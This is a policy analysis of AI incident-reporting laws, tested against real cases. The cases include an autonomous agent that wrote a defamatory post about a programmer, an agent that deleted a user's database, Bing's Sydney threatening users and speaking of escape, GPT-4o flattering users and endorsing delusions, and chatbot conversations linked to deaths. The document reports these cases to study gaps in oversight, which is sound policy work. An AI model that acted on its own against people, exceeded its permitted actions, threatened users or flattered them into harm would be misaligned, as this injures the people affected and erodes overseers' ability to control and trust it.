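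In the espionage campaign, the agent did most of the work and some of the break-ins succeeded. A developer can check both facts for itself and use them to distinguish the campaign from the phishing emails people write with chatbots every day. This distinction addresses a reasonable objection to counting misuse, which is that a developer that reported each banned account would overwhelm the AI Office.

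### Whose model was it?

The attack on Shambaugh would not meet the harm requirement in most of these definitions. It caused no bodily injury. Defamation is mainly a matter for national law, so the EU's rights clause fits poorly even before the Commission's "large scale" test is applied. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1373 because it requires only a documented harm to a real person. Gomez and colleagues rated the case an "alert", their middle category, as a warning sign about loss of control.

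Worse harm would not have produced a report either. If the agent had also published Shambaugh's home address and a reader had gone there and hurt him, the incident could have met the EU definition, which covers indirect harm to health, and perhaps California's loss-of-control trigger. The duty to report would then have fallen on the developer of the model that wrote the post, but nobody could say which developer that was. The Californian and EU deadlines would also never have started for a developer that did not connect its model to the post.

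Finding the operator solves only part of the problem, because the frontier laws put their duties on developers, and a private person running free software at home is not one. If the operator used an open-weight model on a rented machine, the model's developer would have no record of the conversation. If three commercial models were used in turn, each provider would have only part of the record, and a request to draft a blog post about a programmer might look harmless on its own.

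It isn't certain that an agent acted by itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Activity records from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, show the account working for 59 hours without a break and publishing the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have done that alone, but could have typed one instruction to the agent at the start.

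Attribution was easier in the other two cases, but the law had little to do with it. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 on its own service, and Lemkin knew whose product he was paying for. Attribution in the Replit case is still slightly incomplete, because public accounts name two Claude models but don't specify which one issued the command that deleted the data. This would matter if only one of them were above the compute threshold.

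### The records that would settle it

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information an investigator would need to explain an agent's failure: activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Their list applies to these three cases roughly as follows.

| Question | Useful records | Who probably has them |
|---|---|---|
| Which model took the harmful step? | Exact model and version, timestamps, session identifiers | The developer, or the operator if the model ran locally |
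| What did people tell the agent? | System prompt, user's messages, earlier versions of its personality file | The deployer, user or operator |
| Did anyone approve the step? | The model's written reasoning, its planned actions, messages sent during the run | The developer and deployer |
| What could the agent reach? | Permissions, credentials, commands sent to each tool | The deployer or user |
| What did it damage? | The state of the database or account before and after | The deployer, user or victim |

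Outsiders had very little of this in the Replit case. The Stack noted that Lemkin had not published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Many news stories relied instead on the agent's statement that it had "panicked". That statement is poor evidence because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't always match what caused the action. The command log and the agent's permissions would have been much better evidence.

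Investigating Shambaugh's case required the history of SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The published version describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes an instruction not to stand down. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared. Dated copies would show whether a person or the agent had written them. Shambaugh has two copies, one from the operator and one that the agent posted. They match except that the agent's copy lacks the last several lines. Neither shows who wrote each line or when.

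A provider could have supplied the other missing fact. Ezell and colleagues describe a policy under which Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its rules. The operator came forward within about a week of the attack, well within the default period. Any commercial provider with similar retention could have searched its stored outputs for sentences from the post and quickly learned whether its model had written them. The search would fail if the operator ran the model on their own machine or had a contract under which the provider stored nothing. It would also mean searching other customers' conversations, which a provider should not do for every hostile blog post.

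Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period, and for longer if someone opens an investigation or if the agent handles money or sensitive accounts. Reports would contain redacted extracts, and investigators could ask for the rest.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, similarly recommends that governments specify which data frontier developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to those responsible for it. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, which would cover a deployer like Replit. Shambaugh goes further, asking for rules that identify agents, make their owners traceable and require platforms to enforce both. GitHub could have applied such a rule to the MJ Rathbun account before accepting its first code change. The rule would have been harder to apply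 to the agent's blog, which anyone could set up on another host.

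## Would public chatbot breakdowns have been reported?

Anyone could trace the chatbot failures on Bing and X to Microsoft and xAI without searching the providers' logs, because both companies had put their names on the products and users publicly posted the worst replies. It is less clear whether the failures did enough harm to be reportable, since neither chatbot injured anyone, as far as the public record shows.

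### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft opened a limited preview of its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Problems appeared within days. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a conversation, featured on the front page of *The New York Times*, in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. The chatbot also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, according to the South China Morning Post. My Modern Met reproduced a post in which the philosopher Seth Lazar showed the chatbot threatening him and then deleting the threat.

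Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, blamed long conversations. After 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of what it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. This explanation was incomplete, because My Modern Met described an argument about the film *Avatar* that turned hostile almost at once. On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, then loosened the limits slightly a few days later.

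### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok's breakdown was shorter and more public. xAI changed code behind the chatbot's X account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The next day Grok praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had brought back old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts instead of refusing to join in.

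The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok. The company then removed the old instructions, restructured the system and published the chatbot's new system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user's message.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a different explanation on 12 July. According to Maginative, he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be partly right, since a better-trained model might have resisted the bad instructions.

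### Why the US definitions miss both

California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report of either breakdown. Nobody suffered a bodily injury, and offensive speech is not among the acts that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk. Sydney wrote about escaping but did not escape, so there was no loss of control. Lazar's vanishing message doesn't meet the deception trigger either, because nothing suggests that the model was hiding it from its developer. A content filter probably removed it.

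The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury condition, so the result there depends on the meaning of "loss of control". Although both companies lost control of their chatbots in the everyday sense, neither model left the environment meant to contain it, so the Act would miss both cases even on the broad reading. Sydney answered people inside Bing and Grok posted on X, where their makers had put them, and xAI could switch Grok off the same day.

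The two chatbots' models differed in how much computing power was used to train them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the model behind Bing's chatbot, Sydney. That is about a fifth of the American threshold and twice the European one. The Grok posts came days before the launch of Grok 4, so Grok 3 probably wrote them, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If these estimates are right, an amendment covering hateful or threatening speech would have covered Grok but not Sydney under the American threshold. Sydney also had two possible reporters, because OpenAI trained the model while Microsoft ran the product and received the complaints.

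### Is hateful speech a reportable harm in the EU?

Three of the EU definition's four outcomes are easy to rule out. Roose said the conversation left him "deeply unsettled", which is far less serious than a psychological illness that stops someone from living normally. No infrastructure failed, and no property was damaged.

The rights clause applies only if somebody broke an obligation under EU law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity and freedom from discrimination, and many people would say that a chatbot praising Hitler on a large social network violates the dignity of Jewish people, but that alone would not meet the condition.

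One possible source is a 2008 EU decision on racism, which requires member states to criminalize public incitement to racial or religious hatred. That duty falls on governments, and the crimes involve intentional conduct, whereas xAI says the posts were an accident.

A better argument rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to fundamental rights. xAI had bought X in March 2025, so the chatbot and the platform belonged to the same group. An untested update to an account that anyone on X could summon would be fairly good evidence that X neglected this duty, though sixteen hours of hateful posts don't prove it. PolitiFact adds that two months earlier Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted and posted Holocaust denial, so the company knew of the risk.

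The Grok case is arguable under the EU definition, and the outcome depends on how the word "obligations" is interpreted. Grok's posts were public, so they meet the Commission's draft "large scale" test better than most speech would, but none of the draft's main examples concerns speech. The definition would not capture the Sydney case, because Sydney's threats reached adults in separate private conversations, and such threats are mainly a matter for national criminal law.

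xAI could also try to argue that its product had failed and its model had not, since Article 55 covers only models. This probably wouldn't work. Under the Code of Practice the question is whether the model was involved in the harm, and the model wrote the posts. (In practice xAI owed nothing in July 2025, because Article 55 did not yet apply.)

### A warning sign before a school shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, DW (2026) reported. She injured 27 others before killing herself.

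OpenAI had flagged her account eight months earlier. Its monitoring tools picked up conversations describing gun violence, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI referred users to the police only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning in her case.

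No incident definition applies on these facts. A definition based on causation requires that something an AI system did led to someone being harmed. Here the monitoring tools worked, and people decided what to do about the result. A but-for test also excludes the case when applied to the AI, because the attack would probably have happened without ChatGPT. The company's silence might meet that test, because the police might have prevented the attack if someone had warned them. But the definitions cover failures of AI systems and models, which excludes a manager's decision not to call the police.

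Gomez and colleagues discarded the case for this reason, calling the AI "a potential detection channel, not in the causal chain". The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1375, although, according to its guide, editors should find a causal role for the AI system.

A later allegation could make the EU verdict arguable. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, reports a claim that the attacker used the chatbot to plan. If ChatGPT gave advice that helped her kill people, the EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" could cover the deaths, and Article 55 does not say that the harm must happen in Europe. OpenAI held the conversations, so it could have checked them within the ten days the Code allows for a death. The verdict would then depend on how much the advice contributed.

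The case would still fall outside California's definition. The attacker killed eight people and injured 27, below the threshold of more than 50 people, and advice on a shooting is not one of the listed acts. SB 53's 24-hour rule on imminent danger would not have applied either.

### Duties to warn

A duty to warn would require a company to name a user to the police before anyone was hurt, whereas an incident report explains a failure to a regulator afterwards. In June 2025 OpenAI was worried about a user but had no harm to report.

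Fortune (2026) reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, had called for a national threshold for alerting the authorities about flagged users. But the law professor Emily Laidlaw told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. If she is right, a statute could have required exactly what OpenAI did. The word "imminent" is hard to apply to an attack that was eight months away.

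OpenAI has since loosened its standard for contacting the police. By late February it was saying that it would have sent them the messages under its revised policy, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The policy is voluntary, so OpenAI can reverse it at any time, and other companies need not follow it.

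Canada's federal government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that online services, including chatbots, would have to describe any protocols they have for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they use them. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* contrasts this duty to publish with a duty to act. A company that has no protocol could apparently comply without describing one. A new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

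The province is also trying to establish a duty through the courts. On 21 September it and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a practitioner's reading of the complaint, Sharma (2026) counts eight claims and notes that no court has applied the central one, a duty to warn the police, to an AI company. California has a precedent in another profession. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), its Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, while an AI company has a transcript from someone it has never met, who may be writing fiction.

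The EU already has something close to a duty to warn. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the police when they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is "likely to take place". The threat need not be imminent. If the article had applied to OpenAI, the employees who wanted to call the police would have had a much stronger case. But it covers services that store information at a user's request, and it is unsettled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts.

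The main objection to all of these duties is privacy. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that a service can find dangerous conversations only by scanning a vast number of lawful ones, and that people will stop asking about crime, extremism or their own mental health. It cites section 51 of the bill, which would require chatbots to provide crisis-service referrals to users who express an intention to harm themselves or others. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) had already opposed extending an earlier online-harms bill to chatbots.

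This objection is hard to dismiss because ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. If a looser standard led OpenAI to refer one in 100,000 of them each week, police forces would receive 7,000 referrals a week, nearly all about people who were never going to hurt anyone. The Tumbler Ridge account was different because trained staff had read it and some of them were alarmed. A duty that began after human review would produce far fewer referrals than one that began with an automated flag, and it would have covered this case if the reviewers' concern was enough to trigger it.

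### What would a report have added?

Reporting Sydney and Grok to the government would arguably have been pointless, because officials could already read the public posts. xAI noticed Grok's problem on 8 July, so a report due within fifteen days could have arrived as late as 23 July. The company had published its explanation, down to the lines of the prompt, on 11 July. California's short form would have contained less information than that explanation.

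This is convincing for the first notice of a failure but much weaker for the history behind it, as Sydney shows. When Microsoft explained the breakdown, it said it would not typically find long, intricate conversations in internal testing, as quoted in TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge*. Yet on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". Another tester wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The support worker who replied wasn't sure what product they meant. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, at first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then conceded that his team had missed some cases.

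More information emerged slowly. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against moving so fast without further training. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo alleged that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Roose (2024) reports that Microsoft denied this, then confirmed after publication that a small test had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The public learned of the test sixteen months after the breakdown, from a former employee who had been ready to give up about $1.7 million in shares to be free to criticise OpenAI.

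A reporting duty would have revealed earlier complaints or skipped reviews sooner only if the report had to include them. SB 53's form has no question about either. Reports under the EU Code do cover root causes, so an honest final report on Sydney would have had to address the Indian tests. Microsoft's mistaken denial also seems to have come from not checking, and a company has more reason to check before answering a regulator.

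xAI's explanation of the Grok failure leaves similar gaps. The company named the faulty instructions but did not explain who had approved the update, what tests it had passed, or why the fixes after the May episode had not prevented it. A regulator can ask these questions after seeing a failure on the news, and the AI Office no longer has to wait for a report before demanding answers.

That power is of little use when no one outside the company knows about the failure. Niki Sharma says OpenAI has refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province at least knows that the history exists. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police about the account only after the shooting, and the public learned of the staff's debate from *The Wall Street Journal* ten days after the attack.

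## Would sycophancy and other slow, spread-out harms have been reported?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The sycophancy was harder to notice than Grok's antisemitic posts, which anyone on X could read, because each ChatGPT user saw only their own conversations and the first people to try the update seemed to like it.

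### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI explained the failure twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mostly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 and described the training. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

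Results from OpenAI's standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good before release, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers released it anyway because people who tried it came back more often. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) had already listed as open questions what OpenAI knew before the release and who approved it.

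OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

None of these dates would have started a reporting deadline in California. Before the release, OpenAI had at most a warning from its testers, and no bodily injury was known by the time of the rollback. The deception trigger, which requires no injury, fits badly because the model behaved as its reward signals had trained it to, and OpenAI's monitoring exposed the problem within two days. One could still argue that the model got through the user trial by pleasing the participants. The FRONTIER Act would not have captured the update either. GPT-4o never left ChatGPT, and OpenAI could replace it in about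 a day, so neither reading of "loss of control" applies.

The EU definition comes closer because it covers indirect harm to health. According to Georgetown Law, one user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls got the reply "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." If a real patient had stopped treatment on ChatGPT's encouragement and ended up in hospital, that would have been a serious incident. But some of the people who posted these replies were probably testing the chatbot, and OpenAI had no way to tell from a conversation what happened next. A fifteen-day deadline starting on 27 April would have expired on 12 May. No serious injury had been publicly traced to the update by then, so the EU definition missed it too. (Article 55 did not yet apply in any case.)

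As with Sydney and Grok, officials could read about the failure in the news but not about some earlier warnings. In March, before the update, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. The public learned of the emails only in November, from a *New York Times* article that The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

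The emails also suggest that the rollback didn't end the problem. The Decoder notes that OpenAI went back to the March version, which also had sycophancy problems. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, pointed out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while, and asked how often this happened.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave a partial answer on 27 October 2025. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users. City AM's *ChatGPT* implies this number by converting the first percentage into roughly 560,000 people.

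| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thinking, but OpenAI counted that separately.

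These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Someone already having a manic episode may well open a chatbot, and would count towards the 0.07% even if every reply was sensible. Some of the flagged users may also be healthy. OpenAI accepts some false positives so that it misses fewer real cases, and when a condition is rare, even a small error rate can make many of the flags wrong. Among one million users, 0.07% is 700 people. If the system wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be mistakes.

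Anthropic has looked for a related problem in Claude. *Who's in charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that relying on the model distorts what a person believes, values or does. According to Gomez and colleagues, the study found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could still mean more than a thousand of the conversations analysed. But the study measured potential, so it doesn't establish how many of those people were harmed.

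A company could not report either finding as an incident. California's form starts with the date of the incident, which a rate does not have. The health outcome in the EU definition concerns harm to a person, so OpenAI would have to identify someone whose health had suffered. Publishing the 0.07% figure, even repeatedly, would not require the company to file a report.

### Deaths and hospital admissions

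Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in spring 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

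Raine's death could be reportable under the EU definition, which covers a single death and an indirect link. The lawsuit told OpenAI about the alleged link on 26 August at the latest, so under the Code of Practice a report would have been due by 5 September. OpenAI's defence could be right. If he would probably have died without ChatGPT, the but-for test fails. But the Code's "reasonable likelihood" standard is much lower than a court's, and OpenAI held the whole chat history. The case is arguable, and the better view is that the company should report. (GPT-4o reached the market before August 2025, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply for that model.)

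Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If the logs contain that schedule and she followed it, the EU definition would clearly capture her death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let his estate's suit go ahead in April 2026. The word "indirectly" in the EU definition could cover his mother's death as well, though she was not using the chatbot.

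A company can't sensibly wait for the courts to decide causation. A California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge had just approved the plaintiffs' legal team. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more cases in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two for people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

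The lawsuits also give OpenAI a reason not to report. If it did, it would be telling the AI Office that its model was reasonably likely to have contributed to a death while telling a jury that the model hadn't. The Code says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the family's lawyers would still want to read the report.

Companies can take much longer to learn of harm that doesn't kill anyone. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a student with no history of mental illness who used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks. He came to believe that his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025, and ChatGPT kept confirming this belief. He entered a psychiatric ward and had recovered by seven months after his discharge. The Commission's draft guidance counts a hospital stay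 as serious harm, so the case fits the EU definition well if ChatGPT contributed to the illness, as Østergaard believes it did.

But the paper appeared in August 2026, sixteen months after the tariffs, and identifies the patient only as a man in his twenties. OpenAI would struggle to find his conversations and may not have read them at the time. No reporting deadline starts until somebody reads a conversation, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

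### Can a suicide be "loss of control"?

Somebody died in these cases, so they meet SB 53's injury condition. Whether the law would have required a report depends on whether the developer lost control of its model.

A family's lawyer could make a decent argument that it did. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to send people in crisis to a helpline, but admits that the model sometimes doesn't behave as intended and that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If the model didn't behave as trained for weeks and a user died, the developer's controls had failed. The act's liberal-construction clause would also help the family.

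But under that argument, every harmful answer that a developer didn't intend would count as a loss of control, and the trigger would become a general duty to report deaths from faulty products. The text of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), suggests that legislators meant something narrower. Their findings list loss of control beside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as examples of catastrophic risk, and the act separately requires large developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A chatbot that gives a vulnerable teenager terrible answers inside the app where its developer deployed it isn't circumventing oversight. The deaths are therefore better classified as missed, although a court that took the liberal-construction clause seriously could disagree.

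The catastrophe trigger wouldn't have captured these cases either. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that four of the families allege aiding suicide, and one of them also alleges manslaughter. SB 53 lists neither crime. It does list murder, and Soelberg's killing of his mother might well qualify, but Soelberg rather than the model committed it.

The woman with epilepsy died in 2026, after SB 53 took effect, so if the model she used was above the compute threshold, OpenAI has had to decide whether her death is reportable.

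### Grok's sexualised images

Grok's sexualised images of real people, some of them children, were many small harms with one cause. Gomez and colleagues cite the research group AI Forensics, which counted about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. A full day at that rate would produce around 160,000.

The images fall outside the US definitions. They caused no known bodily injury, and Grok made them at users' request, so xAI had not lost control of Grok in any sense the laws plausibly cover. They would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definitions.

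Under the EU definition, the images come much closer to being reportable than Grok's antisemitic posts did. A sexualised picture of an identifiable person is personal data, and EU data protection law generally forbids processing such data without a legal basis. This rule provides the legal "obligation" that the rights clause requires, which was hard to find for hateful speech.

Whether xAI must report depends partly on what counts as one incident, because the draft guidance has a "large scale" test and the Code does not allow mild incidents to be added together. If each picture is an incident, none is large in scale and xAI does not have to report. If the incident is the release of a feature that made such pictures on request, it easily meets the test. The second reading is more natural, since the pictures had a single cause that xAI could remove. However, if xAI used a separate model to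 draw the pictures, Article 55 might not cover that model. The case is arguable, but the argument for a report is stronger.

### Adding small harms together

Unlike a hazard, the psychological harm among ChatGPT's users is already happening, but it is an ongoing condition with no single event to report. A duty to report events therefore handles it badly. If the condition itself triggers a report, the company is always over the threshold and the trigger is meaningless. If it doesn't, officials never hear about the problem.

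Aggregation, which means judging related small events together as one incident, is the simpler of two remedies. The EU already applies it to banks and other financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures of their computer systems. Incidents that are too small to report individually count as one major incident if they recur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and meet the criteria when taken together. Gomez and colleagues list these among the numerical criteria:

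- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- two or more EU member states affected;
- a financial impact above €100,000.

A company can check most of these in an afternoon, and none of them requires a death. The GPT-4o update would have met the first three. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, released the update across ChatGPT and took about four days to remove it. If a rule like DORA's had applied to chatbots, the company could have recognised a reportable incident on the Sunday.

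The thresholds apply less clearly to the other two cases. The 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would exceed a threshold of 100,000 people but fall far below one of 10% of users. Most of Grok's victims weren't its users, so a rule that counts affected clients would leave most of them out. A threshold based on the number of victims might have been reached within 15 hours at the peak rate, but only if every picture showed a different person.

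The figures would also need rescaling. A hundred thousand clients is a lot for most banks, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. A fault affecting one in 9,000 of them would reach 100,000 people, and a product that size probably has such a fault most weeks.

A larger difficulty is deciding what makes events related. Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of shared root cause: technical, capability and contextual. Grok's pictures share one obvious technical cause, and the flattering replies of April 2025 share another. But the deaths and delusions involve different people, lengths of use and probably several versions of the model, so a lawyer could group them all as "sycophancy" or treat each as unique.

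Adding harms together also requires a common scale. Gomez and colleagues write in one place that Grok's images reach the top two of five severity levels when counted together. Elsewhere they write that neither the images nor the psychological harm scored above level three in any single category, because their scale has no good way to score distress or lost dignity. Aggregation won't help much if the total is still rated "moderate".

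OpenAI has found the same problem within individual users' histories. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside an earlier conversation. The company's model now writes short "safety summaries" of worrying conversations, which are kept for a limited time so that ChatGPT can connect the signals. Similar summaries could help a developer recognise a single serious case, but OpenAI's are meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, not to inform a regulator.

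### Reporting a rise above the baseline

The other remedy is tolerance monitoring. The company measures a harm continuously, agrees with the regulator on a normal level, and reports when the harm rises too far above it. Banks treat fraud this way. Nobody files an emergency report about everyday fraud, but a sudden jump in losses gets attention. Gomez and colleagues suggest three triggers for AI: a spike, a sustained rise, and crossing a fixed limit for a particular harm.

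If a regulator based a reporting trigger on OpenAI's psychosis and mania figure, with 0.07% as the baseline, the count would vary from week to week by chance. If users are independent, the standard deviation (the typical size of that variation) is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of users and *p* is the baseline rate. A common choice is to set the trigger three standard deviations above the expected count, so that chance alone would set it off about once in 740 weeks, or 14 years.

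| Weekly users | Expected count | Standard deviation | Trigger level | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 560,000 | 748 | 562,244 | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 700 | 26 | 779 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 8 | 95 | 36% |

The first row is far too sensitive. Users are not independent, so an exam season or a frightening news story could easily move the count by more than 0.4%. A regulator would do better to measure how much the count varied over the past year. If its standard deviation was 3%, or 16,800 people, the trigger would be 610,400. A bad update that raised the count by 15%, to 644,000, would almost certainly set it off in the first week.

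A smaller rise of 6%, to 593,600, usually wouldn't set off the weekly trigger, though it would mean 33,600 more people in trouble every week. A second trigger based on the four-week average could catch it. Averaging four weeks halves the random variation to 8,400 (if the weeks are independent), so the second trigger can be set lower, at 585,200. A lasting 6% rise would probably cross it after a month.

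The third row of the table shows the opposite problem. The number of people in crisis on a companion app with 100,000 users could rise by a third without requiring a report, because the numbers are too small to distinguish the rise from chance. Gomez and colleagues expect that several developers will probably have to pool their data to establish reliable baselines.

Counting people in crisis might not have caught the GPT-4o update, which lasted only four days. Counting bad replies would have been quicker, and it measures something the company controls. OpenAI already does this. It tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, and its automated graders found that 92% of the new version's replies met its standards, compared with 27% for the previous version. With 1,000 test conversations, chance would typically move a score of 92% by less than one percentage point,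 so a fall to 85% would clearly be real. But the test has to cover the fault that occurs, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

### Who sets the baseline?

Companies can't yet compare their figures because they haven't agreed on what to count. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of weekly users who show signs of illness, while Anthropic's figure is the share of interactions that might weaken a person's judgement. A regulator couldn't tell from the two numbers which chatbot was safer. When OpenAI asked trained clinicians whether particular replies were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

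The companies also control the data that monitoring would require. The published figures come from one-off studies they chose to release, while tolerance monitoring needs regular data. If someone who hears voices uses two chatbots, both companies would count that person without knowing about the duplication.

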